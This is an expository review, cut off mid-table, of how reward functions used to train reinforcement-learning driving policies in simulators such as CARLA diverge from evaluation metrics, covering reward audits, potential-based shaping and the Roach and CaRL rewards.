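# Mismatch between simulator training rewards and deployment metrics in autonomous driving

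## Training rewards, benchmark scores and how they come apart

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act by trial and error, using a numerical score for what it does. Researchers in autonomous driving mostly train these programs in simulators, because learning this way involves crashes that would be unacceptable on real roads. A simulator can compute the training score from anything in its own state, such as the exact distance between the car and the middle of its lane. The researchers then judge the trained program mainly on whether it completes a route without hitting anything. A program can earn a high score in training and still crash or stall in this test.

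Papers often use the misleading name "deployment metrics" for their test measures. In this literature, "deployment" nearly always means a run in a simulator or a comparison with recorded drives, and hardly ever means driving on public roads. *Driving Beyond Privilege* (Khanzada and Kwon, 2025), for example, measures all of its deployment metrics in a simulator. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) surveyed about 100 papers and found that most methods put off real-world testing.

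### Learning to drive from a reward

Training produces a policy, a learned rule (in practice a neural network) that maps what the car observes to a driving action or a planned path. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes learning as a loop between the policy and its environment. At each time step, the policy receives an observation, such as a camera image and the current speed, and chooses an action, such as a steering angle and a throttle setting. The simulator then moves the car and the traffic forward by a fraction of a second and returns a new observation and a reward, a single number for that step. An episode is one attempt at the task, from the start until the car arrives, crashes or runs out of time.

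The sum of the rewards over an episode is the return, and training adjusts the policy to make the return as large as possible on average. Most methods also apply a discount factor, γ (gamma), slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots + \gamma^T r_T$$

In Khanzada and Kwon's lane-following task, the policy acts ten times a second, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds. They set the discount factor γ to 1 − 1/333, about 0.997. The discount compounds at each step, so a reward ten seconds away keeps 74% of its value, and a reward at the end of a full-length episode keeps 5%.

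Their simulator is CARLA (Car Learning to Act), an open-source program that Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) built on a video-game engine. It simulates towns with roads, weather, vehicles and pedestrians. A policy sends it steering, throttle and brake commands and gets back images from virtual cameras. CARLA also reports some things more exactly than any camera could measure them, including the position of every vehicle and pedestrian, the force of each collision, and the fraction of the car's footprint that overlaps the sidewalk. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) still describes it as a standard platform for developing and comparing driving algorithms.

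The 2017 paper included a reinforcement learning experiment, and its reward is a good specimen. With *d* for the remaining distance to the goal in kilometres, *v* for speed in km/h, *c* for accumulated collision damage, *s* and *o* for the shares of the car over the sidewalk and the opposite lane, and Δ for the change in a quantity since the previous step, the reward at each step was

$$r = -1000\,\Delta d + 0.05\,\Delta v - 0.00002\,\Delta c - 2\,(\Delta s + \Delta o)$$

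The training reward added 1 point for each metre of progress and subtracted 2 points if the whole car moved onto the sidewalk. The main test, however, was the success rate, the percentage of episodes in which the car reached its goal within a time limit.

### Privileged information as an input and as a reward

Privileged information is exact simulator data that a deployed car would not have. Researchers can give it to the policy as an input or use it to compute the reward, and these two uses have quite different consequences.

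A policy that reads the exact coordinates of other cars from the simulator will need them on every later drive, so it cannot run on a car that has only cameras and radar. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, the rules of a public competition for driving programs, forbids the use of simulator ground truth such as these coordinates. The organisers reject entries that use it and ban the teams that submit them.

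A privileged reward creates no such dependence, because the reward is used only during training. A policy that sees only camera images can learn from a reward based on exact lane geometry and then drive without that information. The policy keeps the behaviour it learned, including any odd habits that happened to raise its reward. Some methods also give privileged data to a critic, a second network that estimates future returns during training and is not used for driving afterwards. Delavari and colleagues describe one such design, in which the policy receives front-camera images and the car's speed, while the critic receives exact distances to pedestrians and vehicles.

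Khanzada and Kwon slightly understate their system's use of privileged information when they state that it enters only through the reward. Their policies also receive a top-down image from a virtual camera 20 metres above the car, in which colours mark road, vehicles and other classes that CARLA fills in from ground truth. A real car would have to estimate such an image from its own sensors. Comparisons among the policies remain fair because they all receive the same kind of image, but the results are for driving with perception largely solved in advance.

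### How often a reward arrives and what it favours

A dense reward gives informative feedback at most steps, while a sparse reward is zero except at rare events, usually success at the end of an episode. Khanzada and Kwon wrote a dense and a sparse reward for the same lane-following task. Their dense reward subtracts the squared distance from the lane centre and the squared error in heading, and favours a speed of about 20 km/h. It also penalises stalling, lane crossings and collisions, adds points for progress, and gives a bonus of 200 for coming within 2 metres of the goal. Their sparse reward is 1 if the episode ends within 2 metres of the goal without a collision, and 0 otherwise.

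Whether a reward is dense is a separate question from whether the policy that maximises it is also the best policy by the deployment metric. For example, a dense reward might give a car 1 point for every step it spends near the lane centre. A car that finishes its route in 400 steps would collect 400 points, while one that crawls along the centre line until the 1,000-step limit would collect 1,000 without ever arriving. Designers add speed terms and stalling penalties to prevent this, but they have to guess the weight of each new term. A dense reward can also track the metric closely. If the reward at each step is the percentage of the route just driven, its undiscounted sum equals the percentage of the route completed.

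A sparse reward can also rank policies differently from their success rates. Under Khanzada and Kwon's sparse reward and discount factor, a careful policy that always arrives, in just under 100 seconds, has an expected discounted return of about 0.05. A hasty policy that arrives in 50 seconds but crashes on 70% of its attempts has a return of about 0.07. The training objective therefore favours the hasty policy, even though it succeeds on only 30% of its attempts. These returns are calculated from their settings and do not describe behaviour they observed.

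In *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto advise that a goal should specify what the designer wants achieved, but not how to achieve it. Designers of most dense driving rewards deliberately go against this advice. They use proxies, which are measurable quantities that stand in for the wanted outcome, and reward shaping, which adds terms that guide learning but aren't part of the goal.

Time-to-collision, one such proxy, is the gap to another road user divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. If a car is 20 metres behind a lorry and closing at 5 metres per second, they will collide in 4 seconds if neither changes speed. Delavari and colleagues surveyed rewards and found some that use time-to-collision to penalise states with a high risk of imminent collision. But this measure misses the risk of following too closely. If the car is 2 metres behind the lorry and travelling at the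 same speed, its time-to-collision is infinite because the gap isn't closing, yet it will hit the lorry if the lorry brakes hard.

### The scores that judge a finished policy

The same survey found that success rate, collision rate and average reward are the most common metrics for evaluating driving policies in CARLA. A study that reports only average reward evaluates the policy on the same reward it was trained to maximize, so it cannot detect a mismatch between that reward and deployment metrics.

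Papers also define "success" differently. In the 2017 CARLA tests, a car could hit something, carry on and still succeed. Khanzada and Kwon require an episode without collisions. Bench2Drive, a CARLA benchmark of 220 short routes, is stricter still. Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *SimLingo* that a route counts only if the car completes it without any infraction, such as a collision, a red-light violation or leaving the road. Driving too slowly is the only infraction allowed.

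CARLA's public leaderboard uses a graded measure instead. The driving score is route completion, the percentage of the assigned route that the car has driven, multiplied by an infraction score that starts at 1 and falls with each infraction. This formula dates back at least to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0*. In version 2.0, each infraction multiplies the infraction score by a fixed factor. For example, a car that drives 80% of its route and hits one other vehicle, at a factor of 0.6, scores 80 × 0.6 = 48. A second such collision would lower the score to 28.8.

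CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* replaced the repeated multiplication with 1 / (1 + the sum of the coefficients for all infractions).

| Infraction | Factor in version 2.0 | Coefficient in version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Collision with another vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Collision with a static object | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 |
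| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 |

The newer formula gives the drive with one collision a score of 80 ÷ 1.7, or about 47, and the drive with two collisions a score of 33.3 instead of 28.8. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable. The leaderboard averages the driving scores of individual routes, so multiplying a policy's average route completion by its average infraction score generally does not reproduce its published driving score.

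In all of these closed-loop evaluations, the policy's actions change its later inputs, so a small steering error can grow into a large one. In open-loop evaluation, a program scores a plan against recorded data, and the plan doesn't affect later inputs. Renz and colleagues warn that there is no evidence open-loop results carry over to closed-loop driving. NAVSIM, a benchmark built on recorded drives, rates each planned path with a PDM score, which combines scores for collisions, road area, time to collision, progress and comfort.

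### Four sources of the gap

A policy can do well in training and disappoint in evaluation because the reward and the metric favour different policies. The 2017 CARLA reward is an example. Each of its terms measures a change since the previous step, so a car loses up to 2 points when it enters the opposite lane and regains them when it leaves. Without discounting, the penalty doesn't depend on how long the car stays there, and it is at most equivalent to 2 metres of progress. But the benchmark's infraction count records a new violation for every 2 seconds in the opposite lane, so 10 seconds there counts as five infractions.

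Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that their reinforcement learning policy drove only 0.18 km between opposite-lane infractions in its training town, compared with 33.4 km for a policy trained to imitate recorded drives. The reward formula would encourage that result, but this does not prove that the formula caused it, because the reinforcement learning policy was poor at almost everything and reached its goal in 7% of episodes in the same traffic.

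Training can also get stuck before it finds the best policy the reward allows, as that 7% suggests. Reaching the goal earned hundreds of points, so the reward strongly favoured arriving. Dosovitskiy and colleagues suggest that the policy did poorly because reinforcement learning is brittle, because they could not search extensively for good training settings, and because urban driving is harder than the tasks on which the method had succeeded before. Sparse rewards make the problem worse, because if an untrained policy's random steering never reaches the goal, every episode returns zero and the policy has nothing to learn from. When Khanzada and Kwon trained a policy with only the sparse reward, it scored 0% on its own lane-following training routes, even though that reward nearly matched the success metric.

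Differences between the training roads and the test roads can also produce a gap when the reward is blameless. The 2017 experiment trained in one CARLA town and tested in that town and in a second one, here in the training weather:

| Task | Reinforcement learning, training town | Reinforcement learning, new town | Imitation, training town | Imitation, new town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 89% | 74% | 95% | 97% |
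| One turn | 34% | 12% | 89% | 59% |
| Navigation | 14% | 3% | 86% | 40% |
| Navigation with traffic | 7% | 2% | 83% | 38% |

The imitation policy was trained without a reward, yet its success on the two navigation tasks fell by more than half on new roads. Such a drop is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that a policy was trained with the wrong reward.

Finally, a policy can match the benchmark perfectly and still drive badly if the metric misses what people want. Version 1.0 of the CARLA leaderboard did not penalize slow driving. According to Renz and colleagues, most entrants drove very slowly, which makes it much easier to react to other road users. CARLA later changed the scoring formula because it found that entrants could raise their scores by stopping before the end of the route.

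Researchers use the word "overfitting" both for a policy that exploits its reward and for a policy that works only on its training roads. Khanzada and Kwon use it both ways in a single paper, describing agents that overfit to hand-crafted shaping terms and a policy that overfits to its training routes. The first problem requires a better reward, while the second requires training on more roads. Applying the deployment metric on the training routes helps to tell them apart. If the policy already fails there, unfamiliar roads cannot be the main explanation. A high return alongside that failure suggests a faulty reward, and a low return suggests that training got stuck, though it is hard to judge whether a return is high or low because the highest achievable return is rarely known. If the policy succeeds on the training routes and fails only on new ones, the unfamiliar roads are the more likely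 cause. The reward may still be at fault, because optimizing it may have produced habits that do harm only on roads outside the training set.

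## An audit of nineteen published driving rewards

The flaws in the 2017 CARLA reward were common. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined the rewards in 19 papers and found problems in nearly all. Thirteen came from leading robotics and machine learning venues and were the only papers on reinforcement learning for driving that the researchers could find there when their survey began. The other six came from respected venues that focus on driving. The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published the study in 2023.

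The group arbitrarily picked 10 of the 19 papers as "focus papers" and reconstructed their rewards in detail. They did this mostly by writing to the authors, because only one of the ten papers thoroughly described its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode.

Knox and colleagues then applied eight checks. Most need no training run, so their results do not depend on how well a particular algorithm learns.

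| Check | What counts as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Terms reward a style of driving, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | 13 of 19 papers used shaping; none of the 8 focus papers among them discussed a guarantee |
| Preference order | A clearly worse drive earns a higher return than a better one | 7 of 9 testable rewards |
| Risk tolerance | The reward favours driving at a crash rate that people would reject | 9 of 9 testable rewards |
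| Learnable loopholes | Trained policies show a bad habit that the reward pays for | One mild example |
| Missing attributes | The reward leaves out an outcome that matters, such as passenger comfort | No count |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome, such as collisions and repair costs | No count |
| Trial and error | Designers tuned the reward by watching what policies learned from it | All 8 papers whose authors described their process |
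| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the problem that the policy had to solve | 9 of 10 focus papers |

Knox and colleagues treat a failure on any of the first four checks as a fault in the reward, and a failure on the others as a warning.

### A parked car and a car that crashes

For the preference check, the group compared two imagined drives, one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it never leaves its parking space. They assumed that anyone with a stake would prefer the parked car. They estimated the undiscounted return of both drives under nine of the focus rewards, leaving out the tenth because collisions appeared to be impossible in its task. Under seven of the nine, the crash had a higher estimated return than staying parked.

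The 2017 CARLA reward is one of the seven. On a 1 km route, a car that crashes halfway at 60 km/h earns 500 points for progress and 3 for its gain in speed. It loses 2 points for leaving its lane and, if damage is measured from 0 to 1 as Knox and colleagues assume, 0.00002 points for the collision. Its return is 501, while the parked car's is 0. The uncertain details hardly matter, because the collision penalty would have to be over 500 points larger for the parked car to score higher.

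A penalty for lost time can have the same effect. Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka's 2019 reward for a CARLA roundabout deducts 0.1 points every tenth of a second and 10 points for a collision. If an obstacle permanently blocks the road, a car that waits 10 seconds loses as many points as one that drives into it. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) warns that a car facing a static obstacle might choose to crash for this reason.

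The best policy under these rewards may still be to finish the drive without crashing. The CARLA reward gives 1,003 points for a completed drive, so a policy that always arrived would score highest. The order of the other two drives matters when training fails to produce such a policy, as it did in the 2017 experiment. One of the seven rewards came from a racing game, and Knox and colleagues say readers should not judge it by road-safety standards.

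### How many crashes a reward will accept

The other two rewards put the parked car ahead of the crash, but this still leaves open how much risk they tolerate. To find out, Knox and colleagues calculated the success probability *p* at which driving and staying parked have equal expected returns:

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

Suppose that a successful trip earns 100 points, staying parked earns 0 and a crash halfway earns −50. Then

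$$0 = 100p - 50(1-p), \qquad p = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

The reward favours driving whenever more than one trip in three succeeds. On a 1 km route, three trips at the break-even point consist of one full kilometre and two half-kilometres that end in crashes. The car therefore covers 2 km and crashes twice, which is one crash per kilometre. The general formula is

$$\text{km per crash} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p} + 0.5\right) \times \text{route length in km}$$

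Under the stricter of the two rewards, from the 2019 system LeTS-Drive, the penalty for a collision is 1,000 × (*v*² + 0.5), where *v* is the speed in metres per second. At the system's average speed, a crash halfway along its 40-metre route returns about −2,342. Idling until the time limit returns −120, and a successful trip returns about −31. Driving and idling therefore have the same expected return when the probability of success is 0.96, or about one crash per kilometre. The study's appendix gives a crash return of −515.71, which omits the speed term, but its break-even figure agrees with the full formula. The other reward, for crossing intersections, breaks even at one crash every 0.11 km.

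The group compared these figures with an estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17, which they made by multiplying that age group's rate of police-reported crashes per kilometre by 37 to allow for alcohol. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than this. Even under LeTS-Drive's reward, a policy that crashed about 2,000 times as often would be acceptable. That ratio implies an estimate of roughly 2,000 km per crash for the drunk teenagers.

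The comparison is admittedly very rough. Police records miss many minor collisions and cover all kinds of road, whereas the two rewards come from manoeuvres of 20 to 40 metres at places where crashes are likely. These differences could explain part of the gap, but probably not a factor of 2,000.

### Raising the penalty for a crash

The obvious remedy is a much larger crash penalty. In the example above, a standard of 2,000 km per crash allows one crash for every 1,999.5 successful trips, so the penalty would have to be 199,950 points.

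Knox and colleagues raise an objection to this remedy themselves. A policy drives badly early in training, and a heavy penalty can teach it not to move. With a penalty of 199,950, a policy that succeeds on 90% of its trips has an average return of −19,905, while a parked car gets 0. The policy would learn to park and would then gain no more driving experience.

They reply that the training method should solve this problem. The reward defines the task, and a poor current policy does not make crashes more acceptable. Designers could start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or begin with a small collision penalty and raise it to its true value as the policy improves. Once the penalty reached that value, training would optimize for the intended goal.

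This answer is plausible, but the group did not test it. For future work, they suggest training a policy on a reward that passes the first three checks.

### Terms that describe how to drive

Knox and colleagues classify a term as shaping if it rewards a way of driving rather than a desired outcome. They were confident that 13 of the 19 papers used such terms, thought two more were arguable, and found none in the remaining four. They acknowledge that the classification is partly subjective because the papers rarely state their true goal.

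The shaping terms included penalties for straying from the lane centre, changing lanes, turning the steering wheel and having the turn signal on, as well as a bonus for overtaking. All of these can favour bad driving in some situations. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

Reward terms for real outcomes also conflict with one another. For example, a car that saves fuel may accelerate less readily when it needs to escape a collision. If the designer has weighted fuel and collisions correctly, the policy with the highest return balances them correctly. But there is no correct balance between avoiding collisions and staying near the lane centre for its own sake, so a policy can earn more shaping reward while driving worse.

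Eight of the ten focus papers used reward shaping, and none of the eight separated the shaping terms from the true reward. Only two acknowledged using shaping, and only one of these, the paper on the racing game, discussed the harm. Its cars did not take the best line around the track, partly because the reward kept them in the middle. Five of the eight did not report the return of their trained policies, which would have helped readers tell a faulty reward from failed training.

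### A form of shaping that preserves the goal

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add frequent feedback without changing which policy is best. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a function that gives each state *s* a number, such as minus the distance to the goal. When the car moves from state *s* to state *s′*, it receives the true reward plus

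$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over an episode of *T* steps, the discounted sum of these extra rewards is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. The last term, Φ(*s*₀), depends only on where the car starts. If the potential is also zero at the end of every episode, shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

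The result has several conditions:

- Φ must depend only on the state, and the state must include everything that affects what happens next.
- The shaping formula must use the same discount factor as training.
- The potential must be zero at the end of an episode, whether the car has arrived or crashed. In tasks that never end, a bounded potential and a discount factor below 1 serve the same purpose.

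The standard setting has a finite number of states, but the cancellation also works for continuous positions and speeds as long as Φ is bounded. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows conversely that any other added reward, apart from simple rescaling, can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extended the theorem by characterising all reward changes that preserve the optimal policies.

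Every term in the 2017 CARLA reward is a change since the previous step, so without discounting the reward telescopes. It has no separate true reward, and it favours arriving only because it breaks the condition that the potential be zero at the end of each episode. If it met that condition, every policy starting from the same place would earn exactly the same return.

### What a lane-centre penalty costs

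An ordinary lane-centre penalty does not telescope. Suppose that at each step a car loses 0.01 times the square of its distance from the lane centre in metres, and that there are ten steps a second. To overtake a slow lorry, it spends 8 seconds in the next lane, 3.5 metres off centre. The cost is

$$0.01 \times 3.5^2 \times 80 = 9.8$$

If the reward also subtracts 0.5 points per second, an overtake that saves 15 seconds gains 7.5 points. The car therefore gets a higher return by staying behind the lorry, even if the road is clear and a good driver would overtake.

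The designer could instead use the same quantity as a potential, with Φ equal to −0.01 times the squared distance. Without discounting, the car would lose 0.1225 points as it pulled out and regain them as it returned, so the shaping rewards for the overtake would sum to zero however long it took. The car would still receive immediate feedback whenever it drifted from the centre or came back.

The guarantee also limits what shaping can do. Under the potential-based version, a car could drive 3.5 metres off centre for most of the route with no lasting penalty. A designer who wants the car to stay in its lane has to include that requirement in the true reward.

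The theorem also doesn't cover how soon training will find a good policy. Some algorithms keep a table of Q-values, which are estimates of the return from each action in each state. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that, for such algorithms, adding potential-based rewards leads to the same updates as starting with Q-values based on the potential. A potential therefore works like an initial guess. A good guess speeds up learning, while a bad one can waste much of the limited training time. As a result, two potentials with the same optimal policy can produce quite different policies after finite training.

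The theorem also doesn't cover new roads, because it compares policies only by their returns on the roads used in training. Two policies with equal returns on those roads can behave differently at a junction that was not in training, and the choice of potential may affect which policy training produces.

### Hierarchical shaping on a race track

Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications*, tried to apply the theorem to driving. In their method, HPRS, the designer lists requirements and sorts them into safety, target and comfort. One of their tasks is to drive a lap of a walled track. The safety requirement is to avoid hitting a wall, and the target is to finish the lap in time. The five comfort requirements concern position on the track, minimum and maximum speed, steering angle and smooth control. The true reward is 1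 for finishing the lap and 0 otherwise.

HPRS builds the potential by multiplying each requirement's score by the scores of all the more important ones. If *L* is the share of the lap completed and *C* is the sum of the five comfort scores, each between 0 and 1, the potential for this task works out as

$$\Psi = 1 + L + L\,C$$

until the car hits a wall, when it drops to 0. Comfort therefore counts for little at the start of the lap and for nothing after a crash. The designer does not have to choose any weights.

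Berducci and colleagues compared HPRS with a reward that experts had written by hand, and with fixed-weight sums of the same requirements. They ran each trained policy for 50 episodes:

| Reward | Lap: no collision | Lap: no collision and finished | Following a car: no collision | Following a car: no collision and finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by experts | 74% | 74% | 97% | 97% |
| Sum with equal weights | 99% | 69% | 74% | 73% |
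| Sum with weights favouring safety | 96% | 75% | 82% | 81% |
| HPRS | 97% | 73% | 100% | 99% |

On the lap task, HPRS reduced collisions from 26% of episodes under the expert reward to 3%, but did not increase the number of finished laps. Cars that would have crashed mostly ran out of time instead. The weighted sums did about as well as HPRS except when the car had to follow another vehicle, where HPRS had a clear advantage. The group also ran its policies on F1TENTH model race cars and described successful demonstrations, but gave no success rates.

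The theorem does not fully cover these experiments. Berducci and colleagues claim that the optimal policy stays the same only for undiscounted episodes, and their shaping reward is Ψ(*s′*) − Ψ(*s*), with no γ. Even in the undiscounted case, the formula as written does not reset the potential to zero at the end. They trained with γ = 0.99, so the terms no longer cancel completely, and at each step the car in effect collects 1% of its current potential. Halfway round the lap, a car that meets all five comfort requirements has a potential of 4 and collects 0.04 per step. Before discounting, 25 such steps are worth as much as the true reward for finishing.

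Comfort thus became part of what the policy was trained to maximise, which may help explain why comfort improved. When the group added the comfort requirements to the potential, the share of time the car stayed below the maximum speed rose from 36% to 99%, and the share with smooth control rose from 32% to 70%. Shaping that met all the theorem's conditions could not have made a comfortable lap worth more than an uncomfortable one, although it might still have influenced which one the car learned. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

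### Choosing the true reward

A guarantee that shaping preserves the goal is useful only if the designer has stated the right goal. Knox and colleagues tried to draft parts of a true reward for driving and found even progress hard to define. They considered rewarding the car for the share of its route that it completes. This gives the same expected reward to a taxi that always drops its passengers off halfway and to one that cancels half its trips but completes the others, though the researchers would much rather use the second.

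Other outcomes have no common unit. Breaking the law can lead to fines, lost time or prison, and late braking can frighten passengers even when the car was never in danger. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing everything in money, so that designers can add the terms without inventing weights. Government agencies already put a price on small changes in the risk of death, and the US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million per statistical life. But they did not build a complete reward this way.

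### Tuning a reward by trial and error

Designers usually write a reward as a sum of terms, train a policy, look at how it behaves and adjust the weights. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had worked this way. This trial and error probably removes the worst loopholes, which may be why the audit found no catastrophic ones. But it also fits the reward to one algorithm and one length of training run, so later comparisons using the same reward unfairly favor that algorithm.

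In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners and found that 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward. To study the consequences, they gave 30 people with training or research experience in the field, most of them graduate students, an hour to solve a small problem. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and the aim is to spend as many of 200 steps as possible not hungry. Participants chose an algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

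A reward of 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise would have been enough, because all the available algorithms could learn from it. Yet 97% of participants added shaping, and 53% submitted a reward whose optimal policy failed at the task in at least some grid layouts.

Participants made most of these mistakes because they ranked the four conditions from best to worst and gave each a number, without working out what the numbers would add up to over time. One participant gave 0.3 points for being hungry but not thirsty, so the best policy was to stand by the water and drink forever. The driving equivalent is the car that crawls along the lane centre to collect points.

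Booth and colleagues also found that 15 of 22 participants had overfitted their rewards, meaning that a reward they had tried and discarded did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. This definition is lenient, since even a sensible choice could do worse than an alternative with one of the algorithms.

Their computer experiments provide stronger evidence. They trained agents on 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did at the real task. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07 (1 would mean an identical order). A driving team that copies a published reward but changes the discount factor may therefore get very different results. The size of the difference is hard to predict because the experiments used only this one small grid.

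### Rewards since the audit

Later surveys suggest that practice has changed little. Abouelazm and colleagues found that most of the driving rewards they reviewed simply added their terms together. Others used weights, usually tuned by hand, and none adjusted to the driving context. Some of these rewards had also been in the earlier audit, so the two studies are not fully independent. The only method they found for validating a reward was the set of eight checks, and they considered searching for loopholes by hand impractical for a task as complex as driving.

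A broader review of CARLA research, published by Delavari and colleagues in 2025, includes a table of reward terms. The table cites 72 papers that penalise collisions, 59 that reward keeping to a suitable speed and 38 that penalise distance from the lane centre or planned path. Only 26 reward reaching the goal, and 14 reward progress towards it. The review lists distance from the lane centre as a safety term, although Knox and colleagues would call it shaping.

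Checking whether a reward ranks a crash below a parked car is much easier than searching for loopholes, yet a recent reward fails this check. In *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in the MetaDrive simulator. Their reward gives 1 point per metre of progress and a small amount for speed, and deducts points for distance from the lane centre and 40 points for a crash. A car that drives 60 metres along the lane centre and then crashes scores at least 20, while a car parked in the middle of its lane scores 0.

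Li and colleagues compared their method with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, by average return, which was close to 200 for theirs and below 150 for PPO. Because their reward penalises a crash by no more than it gives for 40 metres of progress, the higher return does not show which policy crashed less often. A reward with this flaw can still produce a policy that rarely crashes, and one paper cannot represent everything published in 2026.

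## Replacing a many-term reward with route completion

Designers have had a practical reason to write driving rewards with many terms, since several groups reported that simpler rewards gave a policy too little guidance around other cars and pedestrians. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) challenged this view by training policies in CARLA on a reward whose only source of points was the percentage of the route driven. They compared it with the many-term reward of Roach, a popular reinforcement learning planner. The many-term reward did better with the usual training settings. With settings suited to much larger amounts of data, the many-term reward failed almost completely, while the simple reward improved.

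### The terms of the Roach reward

Zhang, Liniger and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach*, built Roach as a teacher. It drives with exact simulator data, and a camera-based policy then learns to copy it. Roach sees a top-down image, drawn from ground truth, of the road, the planned route, traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians. It acts ten times a second, and its reward at each step is the sum of five terms:

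| Term | Points at each step |
|---|---|
| Speed | 1, minus the difference between actual and desired speed divided by 6 m/s |
| Position | −0.5 for each metre from the centre line of the route |
| Heading | −1 for each radian between the car's direction and the route's |
| Steering | −0.1 if the steering command changes by more than 0.01 |
| End of episode | −1 minus the speed in m/s for a collision or for running a red light or stop sign; −1 for straying 3.5 metres from the route or standing still for over 90 seconds |

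Hand-written rules set the desired speed, which is 6 m/s on a clear road and falls steadily to zero as the car approaches an obstacle or a red light. The rules that detect obstacles come from Autopilot, a simple rule-based driver for CARLA.

The speed, position and heading terms come from Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), *End-to-End Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Implicit Affordances*. They added the heading term because a car that weaved around the lane centre earned almost as much as one that drove straight. The speed term was essential for braking. When they kept the desired speed constant, the policy could learn about red lights and pedestrians only from the penalties that ended its episodes. It ran 69% of traffic lights and hit 58% of the pedestrians in its way, compared with about 2% and 18% under the full reward. Since lights in CARLA are green only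 about a quarter of the time, a car that ignored them would run about 75%.

These hints helped, but a policy that learns from hand-written rules also learns their mistakes. Zhang and colleagues reported that Roach braked on motorways for vehicles in neighbouring lanes because the detector had wrongly treated them as obstacles during training. Roach also tended to collide after right turns, where the detector had a blind spot. They suggested improving the detector or using a less artificial reward without the rules.

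The desired position causes a similar problem. A route planner chooses the lane and the exact places where the car must change lanes, and the episode ends if the car strays too far from that path. If another vehicle is in the way, the car has to stop in the road and wait for a gap. Jaeger and colleagues found that Roach often didn't stop and instead changed lanes into the other vehicle.

### Why a car waits at a green light

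About 2 million steps into training, Jaeger and colleagues saw a car trained on the Roach reward standing at a green light. The reward makes this a profitable habit for a policy that cannot yet drive well:

1. While the light is red, the desired speed is zero. A car that stands still in the middle of its lane gets 1 point per step, the highest possible score.
2. When the light turns green, the desired speed rises to 6 m/s. The stationary car now gets 0 points per step, so it gains nothing but loses nothing either.
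3. Driving off would earn up to 1 point per step, but an unskilled policy will probably crash. A crash at 6 m/s costs 7 points and ends the episode, so the car also loses everything it could have earned later.
4. The light soon turns red again, and the stationary car goes back to earning 1 point per step without any risk.

If a traffic light is green for 10 seconds and red for 30, a stationary car collects 300 points per cycle and a car that drives perfectly collects 400. With Roach's discount factor of 0.99, a policy that would crash within about five seconds of setting off gets a higher return by staying where it is. The rule against standing still for over 90 seconds does little to deter this, because discounting reduces a loss 900 steps away to about 0.01% of its size.

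The Roach reward also has no bonus for reaching the destination. Zhang and colleagues gave the car a new destination whenever it reached the old one, so an episode continued until the car committed a fault. The total reward therefore had no upper limit, and it depended more on how long the car avoided faults than on how far it drove.

A perfect driver still earns more reward than a car that waits, so the waiting mainly happens because training gets stuck before it finds the best policy the reward allows. Many training runs eventually got past this, but their policies still slowed down for green lights. In one example, the car slowed from 4 to 3 m/s as it approached the light and sped up to 5 m/s after passing it. Jaeger and colleagues presume that slowing down raised the car's chance of meeting the next red light. This explanation is consistent with the reward, but they did not test it.

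### A reward based on progress

Jaeger and colleagues replaced the five terms with this formula:

$$r_t = RC_t \times \prod_i p_{t,i} - T$$

*RC* is the percentage of the route that the car drives during the step. Each *p* is a soft penalty, a factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the points for progress while the car is breaking a rule:

| Soft penalty | Factor |
|---|---|
| Driving on the sidewalk or in an oncoming lane | 0 |
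| Distance from the nearest lane centre, outside intersections | Falls from 1 at the centre to 0 on the lane marking |
| Speeding | Falls from 1 at the limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it |
| Time-to-collision: a forecast shows a collision within 1 second | 0.5 |
| Discomfort | Falls from 1 to 0.5 as the car exceeds more of six limits on acceleration, jerk and turning |

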